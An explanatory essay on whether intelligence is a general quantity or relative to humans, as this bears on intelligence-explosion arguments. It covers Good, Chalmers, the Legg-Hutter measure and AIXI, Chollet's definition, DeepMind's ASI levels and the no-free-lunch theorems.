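# Is intelligence general or relative to humans? The dispute in arguments for a technological singularity

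## What does the singularity argument assume about intelligence?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that would follow the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. The usual argument for expecting one relies on an *intelligence explosion*, in which each AI system in a series designs a more capable successor, so that capability rises very fast. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have argued about it since the 1960s. The dispute is partly about engineering, such as how quickly research can go and how many chips it needs, and partly about the word "intelligence". Supporters usually treat intelligence as a quantity, like mass, that any system can have more or less of. Many critics reply that the word has a clear sense only where people are the standard of comparison, and that the phrase "a thousand times more intelligent than ours"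 may have no definite meaning when applied to a mind.

The word "singularity" is used loosely. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced it in 1983 and popularized it with a 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*. In mathematics it means a point where a quantity grows without bound. Some models of an intelligence explosion contain such a point, but Forethought, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity.

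### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Later writers have not always included that condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which defends the argument, ends its quotation of Good just before it.

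The definition puts the machine far above human level, so Good also needed a reason to think someone could build it. In 1962 B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since reproduction is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation to support the doubling. This step assumes that intelligence is a quantity that more money can increase, and a reader who doubts that can object to the argument before it reaches the intelligence explosion.

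Good also recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because the new machine would take its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his timetable but is little evidence about whether machines could repeatedly design better machines.

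### Chalmers's reconstruction

Good's argument takes up three sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spread it out so that an opponent would have to point to the step that fails. He distinguished three levels. "AI" in his sense is at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly what people now call AGI, artificial general intelligence: a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The common name for this last level is *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than people across virtually all tasks of human interest. The argument then runs:

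1. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, on the same condition.
4. Therefore, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the argument is less hurried than its reputation.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight ought to manage it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method that yields AI is *extendible*, meaning that people can easily improve it to get something more intelligent. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as Chalmers observes,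 getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain more exactly only gives a better copy of the same brain. Learning algorithms, however, can usually be improved.

The third premise is Good's loop, which Chalmers states as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If each system AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, enough repetitions will reach superintelligence, provided that steps of size δ add up to that much. The premise depends almost entirely on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that this could fail. A 10% gain might yield only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case intelligence would level off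 about 21% above where it started, too small a gain to count as an explosion. He is optimistic because small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in what gets designed, as when Turing's abilities produced the computer and an average person's would not have.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers recalls a teacher who pointed out that Good's reasoning applies equally to teaching. If a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers, then a superteacher would train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Nobody expects this, because a teacher who is 10% better may not turn out pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains have limits. This parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot make Good's argument persuasive. Its defenders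 need some fact about designing machines that does not hold for training teachers. They may well have one, since a designer can replace a machine's "brain" and a teacher cannot replace a pupil's, but that is an engineering claim that needs evidence. Chalmers thinks the outcome may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

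The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk and objected, in a commentary for IEET, a futurist think tank, that "absent defeaters" covered anything that might get in the way. If so, the conclusion would be empty, because it would amount to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. The published version defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops intelligent systems from *using* a capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. If the loop stalls because each generation finds the next one harder to design, premise 3 is false and no defeater has intervened. Chalmers grants that a shortage of resources might count either as a circumstance that blocks the capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there. A shortage of chips could therefore leave the argument untouched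 or refute it, depending on how the shortage is classified.

Pigliucci also objected that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them, but he uses the phrase "more intelligent than", which he leaves to intuition, so the objection is partly right.

### Four jobs for one word

The argument needs intelligence to be four things at once.

The singularity argument assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale. "AI+" makes sense only if people can say which of two systems is more intelligent, and steps of size δ require them to say by how much. Chalmers acknowledges this, and adds that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which the argument fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary intuition about what counts as much more intelligent.

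The scale also has to keep its meaning above the human level, where intuition has the least evidence to draw on. People know roughly how they differ from mice because they can test both, but nobody can make the same comparison between a person and AI++. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reads Good as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. Thorstad is willing to grant the concept for the sake of argument, but he asks for clarification when it has to support a claim such as a 33-million-fold rise in machine intelligence over fifty years.

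The argument next requires intelligence to produce more intelligence. *Recursive self-improvement* is a repeating loop in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI. Forethought applies the term even when humans still do almost all the work, and to loops whose gains soon stop. An intelligence explosion is only one possible result of such a loop. Evidence that AI helps to build AI is thus evidence of recursive self-improvement, but whether the loop accelerates depends on the growth equations.

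Finally, the singularity argument assumes that intelligence turns into power over the world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, distinguishes intelligence, knowledge and control, which arguments about superintelligence often merge. Luuk defines intelligence as skill at picking hypotheses that will survive a test, knowledge as what a system can already look up without running an experiment or gaining new permissions, and control as the set of actions it can carry out with the tools, access and authority it has. By these definitions, a brilliant system with no laboratory and no permissions has high intelligence but little control. What it could do about that is a question about limits on power rather than about intelligence.

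One quantity might fill all four roles, but the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" doesn't guarantee this. Chalmers saw the difficulty and wrote a second version of the argument that doesn't use the word. It requires a capacity, G, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. It also requires that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, another capacity that people care about. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, G explodes and H rises with it.

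This version improves on the first because it replaces a vague assumption with links that someone can check. It also shows how much the first version took for granted. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that scientific ability would rise with G than that happiness would, and he warns that abilities correlated in humans may not be correlated in machines. He does soften the requirement, since G need not track H itself if it tracks the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a machine that is good at programming but bad at diplomacy might still build a system that is good at diplomacy.

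### Two readings of "intelligence"

On the *general* reading, intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, defined without reference to any species. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a mathematical measure. On the *human-relative* reading, intelligence is ability measured against what people can do or care about.

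The singularity argument describes intelligence relative to humans more than its supporters tend to notice. Good compares his machine with "any man", and Chalmers defines his levels by reference to average and exceptional humans. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which presumably means domains that interest humans. Yet an intelligence explosion that leaves people far behind seems to require a general notion of intelligence, since after a few generations of machines humans are no longer a useful standard of comparison.

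An argument can slide unnoticed from the human-relative reading of intelligence to the general one if it uses "smarter" for both. Suppose researchers write a thousand problems in mathematics, law, medicine and programming, and the best human expert solves 700 while machine A solves 990. On the human-relative reading, A is more intelligent than any person at the things the test covers. Someone then infers that A must be better than people at everything, including work whose quality nobody knows how to judge. The test does not directly support that inference, because its writers could include only problems they knew how to mark.

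The difficulty is worse in the next generation. A's successors, B and C, both solve all thousand problems, so the test cannot show whether C is more intelligent than B. Claiming that C is more intelligent requires either a harder test or a notion of intelligence that does not come from human tests.

Good's first step holds up quite well against this objection. Machine design is a human activity, and people can measure many of its results, such as whether a new program runs faster than the old one, whoever wrote it. The later steps are weaker because they use success at designing machines as a proxy for success at all intellectual activities, and then for whatever lies beyond them.

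The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote one of the 26 commentaries, raised the more general worry that any measure humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that a human-centred measure at least captures something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. He added that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure. This is a good answer to someone who thinks human-relative intelligence is too parochial to matter. But the argument has to use the same measure throughout, so anyone who accepts the answer must show that the human-centred quantity, whatever it is, also amplifies itself.

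Müller and Cannon find a similar shift in the meaning of "intelligence" in the related argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival. Its premises are that superintelligence is coming and will escape control, and that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They say the first premise is about an agent like us but cleverer, which could reflect on its goals and revise them, while the second is about an agent that efficiently pursues whatever goal it has. They think that if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, one of them is false, and if it means different things, the conclusion does not follow. They call the human-like kind "general" and the goal-pursuing kind "instrumental", although the instrumental kind is much closer to the general reading described above. Their example of instrumental intelligence is a program that beats every human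 at chess and knows nothing of the world beyond the board. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defended the argument in a reply, but agreed that their version captures an important part of how many researchers think about the danger.

### Three separate claims, and two camps

The word "singularity" often refers to three different predictions: that machines will surpass people, that they will do so explosively, and that the result will be nearly omnipotent. Each needs its own support, and a person can accept the first and reject the others.

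Several people have taken similar positions. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, as Chalmers reports, allowed that there might be hundreds of AI+ systems but saw little reason to expect AI++. Chalmers replied that speed and numbers could largely substitute for extra intelligence, since a system that did in one second what took the Manhattan Project five years would be far beyond us whatever its IQ. The economist Robin Hanson thought cultural development and the slow rise in IQ scores would bring growth to superhuman levels anyway, with no special explosion. Chalmers objected that this would take too long, because three IQ points a decade makes only 90 points in 300 years, well short of the gap between a human and a mouse. Thorstad is prepared to suppose that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good grounds for the sustained acceleration that would have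 to follow.

The third claim goes furthest beyond the original arguments. Good expected ultraintelligence to transform society "in an unimaginable way", a dramatic prediction that still falls short of omnipotence. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to limit both speed and intelligence, and leaves open which practical abilities would increase along with the others. Luuk assumes a superintelligent system for the sake of argument and expects it to make much faster progress in purely digital work, but slow progress wherever it has to wait for physical experiments.

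The defenders include Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and MIRI. They differ over dates and probabilities, but all hold that machines could have more of some capacity than humans do, and that having more of it would help them gain still more. The critics have less in common. Some, like Dennett, question the measure of intelligence. Others, like Thorstad, do not contest the concept but dispute the predicted growth, and others, like Luuk, examine the obstacles between having a clever idea and changing the world with it. When Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries on his paper, he counted about four that thought a singularity likely, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that rejected the idea outright.

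## Can intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

An IQ score can't be used to compare a person with a machine, because it only ranks a person against other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute scale that would also cover dogs, flies and chess programs. They collected existing definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition as an equation that makes no reference to humans. It is still the strongest attempt at a general definition, and most of the later arguments are about whether the equation defines a single scale.

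### A score averaged over all computable worlds

In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, sees the coins, and gets a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess. The agent isn't told the goal in words and has to work it out from the rewards, as a dog does in training.

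The *universal intelligence* of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here μ is an environment and π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum Υ (upsilon) is therefore a weighted average of the agent's success across the environments in E, in which each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

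Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but the people who write intelligence tests mark 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter's weights favour agents that make the simpler guess.

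The resulting ranking is partly intuitive. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation would outscore Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. Because much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses, they wondered whether people would score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms.

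AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, is at the top of the scale. It first treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as in the formula. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then searches every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those weights.

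AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note until the thirteenth round, when the player is shot for saying it. An intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes" by then and will die, while a very unintelligent one may survive by luck. AIXI's choices are claimed to be the best only on average. That claim is nearly true by definition, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI and both use the same weights. How much AIXI's top score means depends on whether those weights are right.

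### The choice of reference machine

A program has a length only in a particular programming language, so to define K, Legg and Hutter had to fix a *reference machine*, a universal computer on which all the programs run. Much can depend on this choice. Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, and their shortest programs were one, two and three bits long. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist is mediocre in A and good in B and C. On a second machine, C has the one-bit program and A the three-bit program, so A's weight falls to 1/8 and C's rises to 1/2.

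| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score, first machine | Score, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.6375 |

The specialist is more intelligent than the other agent on the first machine and much less intelligent on the second. Neither agent has changed, and each receives the same reward as before in every environment.

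The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translator program, so changing machines alters K by at most a constant number of bits. This matters little for an object with a complexity of millions of bits. But the shortest programs get most of the weight in the Legg-Hutter sum, and for those a few bits can be decisive. In the toy case the constant is two bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a paper on training predictors towards the universal ideal, bounds the change in a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 4 to the power of the constant, so a constant of only ten bits allows a change of up to about a millionfold.

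Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how severe the effect could be and described their results as "entirely negative".

Leike and Hutter's main device is the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they construct a universal machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. An AIXI built on this machine starts out assigning a probability close to 1 that departing from the policy leads to what they call hell. Following the policy never produces evidence against this,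 because the environment behaves normally until the agent departs from it. So AIXI keeps following the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is close to zero. For example, if the policy is to predict one bit in three correctly, AIXI will continue to do so, even though random guessing would get about half the bits right.

An AIXI built on one reference machine can score as close as you like to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Leike and Hutter also start with a given AIXI and choose a measure that puts nearly all its weight on an environment where that AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine.

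Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this does not distinguish AIXI, because every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. There is always some environment that rewards an agent at just the point where a rival would act differently. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

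This problem is much less severe for pure prediction. A predictor that starts with the wrong weights makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the data correct it. But an agent sees only the data that its own actions produce, so it may never try the action that would reveal its mistake. Forcing the agent to explore helps. One agent modified in this way eventually does well on average whichever machine its designer chose, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

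Defenders can fairly reply that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, and hoped that their results would guide a search for a natural one. But the bad machines are hard to rule out. Requiring that a machine can simulate an ordinary one with a short translator would not exclude the dogmatic machine. If that machine lets AIXI disobey only when AIXI expects a reward below one in a thousand, the translator needs at most ten bits. Calling a machine "ordinary" also presupposes a reference machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by finding a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

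More recent writers have accepted that the choice of machine is arbitrary and tried to work around it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice that people can settle on without any deeper reason for it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes theorists' standard practice of relying only on results that hold for every universal machine. That works well for prediction but leaves little basis for ranking agents, because the ranking changes with the machine. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) remark in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that practical estimates of complexity tend to converge across "natural" machines, so the worst case may be unrepresentative.

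Universal intelligence is still not a measure of humanness, since a non-human mathematician could choose a reference machine as well as a human could. But there are infinitely many universal scales, and the choice between them has to rest on something outside the mathematics. If people choose a machine because it gives short programs to the environments that seem simple to them, they reintroduce a human standard.

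### Three further doubts

Even with the machine fixed, nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity. No finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random, but people use the tests anyway. Similarly, one could estimate the score by generating many environments, running the agent in each and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) tried this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that a practical test is not straightforward to build because the measure is computable only in the limit. This seems a sufficient answer if the question is whether the concept makes sense.

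Legg and Hutter's definition is less satisfying as a guide to real machines, which have to economize on computation, because it deliberately leaves out efficiency. If an absurdly large look-up table of stored answers did well across many environments, they would call it intelligent regardless of how it worked. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence.

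Researchers at DeepMind also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a resource-limited approximation of the universal ideal. Zenil and colleagues dispute this. They tested 26 versions of language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on predicting the next digit in sequences produced by simple programs. A predictor that averages over programs and gives a tenth of its weight to a basic statistical code can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind that code. Every model exceeded this limit. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind and the median was 36.5 bits behind. These models were fairly small, and Zenil and colleagues think that frontier systems that also build and test explicit programs are better candidates for approximating the ideal. Still, higher benchmark scores are not yet evidence that a model would score higher on a universal measure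 of intelligence.

Another problem is that AIXI cannot include itself in its model of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his brain. A real AI, however, runs on hardware inside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They proved that this predictor can fail even in a world where each reward is just the action taken, if an adversary picks the actions.

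Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a better repair. They used a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to widen AIXI's set of hypotheses to include worlds containing agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter also co-wrote, builds on this to describe agents that are uncertain about themselves as part of the universe and can predict one another consistently. In theory, this work largely answers the original objection. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent with the reflective oracle still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it treats recursive self-improvement. Such an agent has no obvious use for a cleverer successor. The best formal theory of general intelligence therefore explains almost nothing about recursive self-improvement, which an intelligence explosion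 requires.

The last doubt is whether people, who live in one world, should care about success averaged over all computable worlds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. Edmonds objected that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible, and Legg and Hutter answered that those theorems weight all problems equally, which their measure does not.

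As a compromise, Genewein and colleagues propose restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A softer one would keep every task but give some more weight, which they suggest doing by choosing a different reference machine. This is sensible, but it blurs the line between general and human-relative intelligence, because with a suitable machine the "universal" score mostly measures performance on things people care about.

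### Chollet: choose the tasks first

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought the definition should have started with this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he disagrees with Legg and Hutter about both what to measure and which tasks to measure it on. He separates intelligence from skill. A developer can get a system to any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, and the system may be no better at anything else. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of being allowed to play against it.

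Chollet defines intelligence as the *efficiency* with which a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks, taking into account how much new situations differ from old ones. In his formal version, the intelligent system writes a "skill program" that answers the test questions. The system revises this program using feedback it gets in training. During evaluation, the finished program must handle situations that may be quite new. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one whose program does better is more intelligent.

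Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue low because it can do only one thing, while Chollet does so because the intelligence belonged to the engineers who wrote it. Their real disagreement is over the enormous look-up table, which Legg and Hutter would accept as intelligent and Chollet would regard as stored skill.

Chollet's case for a human standard rests on an analogy with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so their results could be used to extract a general fitness factor. But this factor wouldn't imply that a very fit person could cope with the surface of Venus. Human bodies are general only within a narrow range of environments, and he argues that the same is true of human minds. People are nearly optimal at finding the *shortest* route through a small number of points on a map, a task that resembles navigation. When asked for the *longest* route, they do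 worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and are effectively unable to do it in four.

He concludes from this that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, that the choice of range is subjective, and that the human range is the only one researchers can currently assess. "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary", he writes, and he names Legg and Hutter's measure among the views he rejects. A fair test would also have to fix what the test-takers know beforehand. He proposes the knowledge that developmental psychologists think infants are born with: a basic grasp of solid, lasting objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. His ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few grids of coloured squares, rely only on this knowledge.

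The argument is strong as a point about testing, because nobody can write or mark a test for tasks they can't recognize. It is weaker as a point about what intelligence is, and Chollet doesn't take it that far. He says that his definition is not the "one true" definition, and he allows that people might build systems with "intelligence beyond that of humans", which would generalize better than humans do or over a broader range of tasks. His formalism also assumes a fixed universal machine to run its programs, so it still depends on the choice that troubled Legg and Hutter, as well as on a second choice, the range of tasks, which he makes explicitly.

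*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, warns that defining intelligence as learning efficiency risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. That objection applies more to the ARC test than to the definition, but it shows how quickly a definition scoped to humans can narrow to whatever its test contains.

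Chollet's view conflicts with only part of the singularity argument. It is consistent with Good's first step, because AI research falls within the human range of tasks, but not with the step from there to superiority at everything.

### DeepMind's compromise

Genewein and colleagues use both approaches. They take the Legg-Hutter score as a theoretical background, with AIXI as its unreachable upper limit, but add that their use of it is "not literal". They define the levels that matter in practice by comparison with people. They set AGI at the level of the median human, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. This is a much more demanding standard than Chalmers's AI+, which only has to surpass the best single person.

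The paper concedes that a standard based on human performance rises over time, because people with better tools and textbooks can do more. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task. The paper therefore limits the humans in the comparison to the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with that technology, and should do so perhaps ten times faster. The paper also considers defining ASI as the point at which human help no longer improves the system's results, but rejects this partly because the bar might be far higher if people can use AI to extend their own abilities.

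This definition is practical because one can make a rough judgement from what whole research fields achieved in a decade, even though nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts and take away everything invented since 2010. The universal measure adds a coherent sense in which agents can be better or worse at achieving goals in general. Its maximum does not refer to people, and nothing in the theory marks the human level as special. Someone who thinks that "more intelligent than any human" is meaningless has to explain what is wrong with the formula. Objecting to the reference machine isn't quite enough, because the phrase has a clear meaning for any fixed machine.

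However, the compromise does not connect its human-based definitions of AGI and ASI to the Legg-Hutter scale. No one has located the median human on that scale, so the distance on it from AGI to ASI is unknown. An ASI could even score lower than an AGI. In the toy case, suppose people care only about environments B and C. The generalist beats the specialist at everything they care about, but still has lower universal intelligence on the first machine. Genewein and colleagues also expect real systems to be jagged, far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others, even though the ideal measure rises smoothly with computing power.

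The scale also fits poorly with an intelligence explosion, because every score lies between 0 and 1. If a person scored 0.2, nothing could be more than five times as intelligent, and a series of machines that each beat the last by a fixed amount could not continue for long. Intelligence could rise without limit if the scale were stretched, for instance by counting how many times the remaining gap to the maximum has halved. But this is the rescaling problem that Chalmers acknowledged, and the Legg-Hutter formula gives no reason to prefer the stretched scale.

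The argument can use the part of the definition that compares ASI with humans. A system that outperforms a whole research field at virtually any problem would outperform the field of AI research at designing AI, which is a modern version of Good's first step. But ASI has this ability by definition, so the ability is not evidence that a system at the median human level would ever become ASI.

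## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence?

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all search or learning methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem counts equally. Critics of the singularity argument have used them to deny that general intelligence exists. They argue that if no method is better overall, a machine can only be better suited to certain problems, so "more intelligent" has no meaning unless those problems are specified. Both sides accept the proofs but disagree about whether an average over every possible problem is relevant to the problems that minds actually face.

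### The smallest case

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered programs that look for the best point in a finite set. A problem is a function f that gives each point a value. The program picks a point, sees its value, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next point. After m different points it has a list of values, d. For any two search programs a₁ and a₂,

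$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible function. Across all problems, then, any list of values is as likely with one program as with the other, and so is any measure of success that depends on the list. A program that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that descends. If a program beats random search on some problems, it must do worse than random search on the rest. The theorem counts how many points a program examines and ignores how much computing it does between them.

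There are no-free-lunch theorems for search, for optimization and for learning from examples, and Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, trace them all to the same basic insight. The learning version bears most directly on intelligence, and its smallest interesting case is easy to check by hand. There are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, a, b and c. A learning rule uses the values at a and b to predict the value at c. In the table, the rule "copy" predicts the same value as at b, and "switch" predicts the opposite.

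| a | b | c | Copy | Switch | Equal weights | Weights favouring constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
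| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Both rules are right for four of the eight functions, and so is every other rule. The functions come in pairs that agree at a and b and differ at c, such as 000 and 001. A rule uses only the values at a and b, so it gives the same prediction for both functions in a pair and is right for exactly one of them. There are four pairs, so every rule gives four right predictions.

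The same counting works at any size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives the example of an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly as many of them map 0 to 9 as map 0 to 0, though most people would guess that the unknown function maps 0 to 0.

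The last column of the table replaces the equal weights with 1/4 for each of the two constant functions, 000 and 111, and 1/12 for each of the other six. Copy is now right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and switch with probability 1/3. If the extra weight went to the alternating functions, 010 and 101, instead, these probabilities would be reversed.

A rule can beat chance only if the two members of at least one pair have different weights. Doubling the weight of both 000 and 001 makes the weights unequal but still leaves every rule at one half, because the two members of each pair still have the same weight.

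### Why assume that problems have patterns?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the theorem for classification, where the average error with two classes is exactly one half. They think its use against general-purpose learning fails because the theorem gives every possible function equal weight. If every function is equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies are no evidence about whether the sky will be blue or green tomorrow. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so a specialist would do no better than a generalist.

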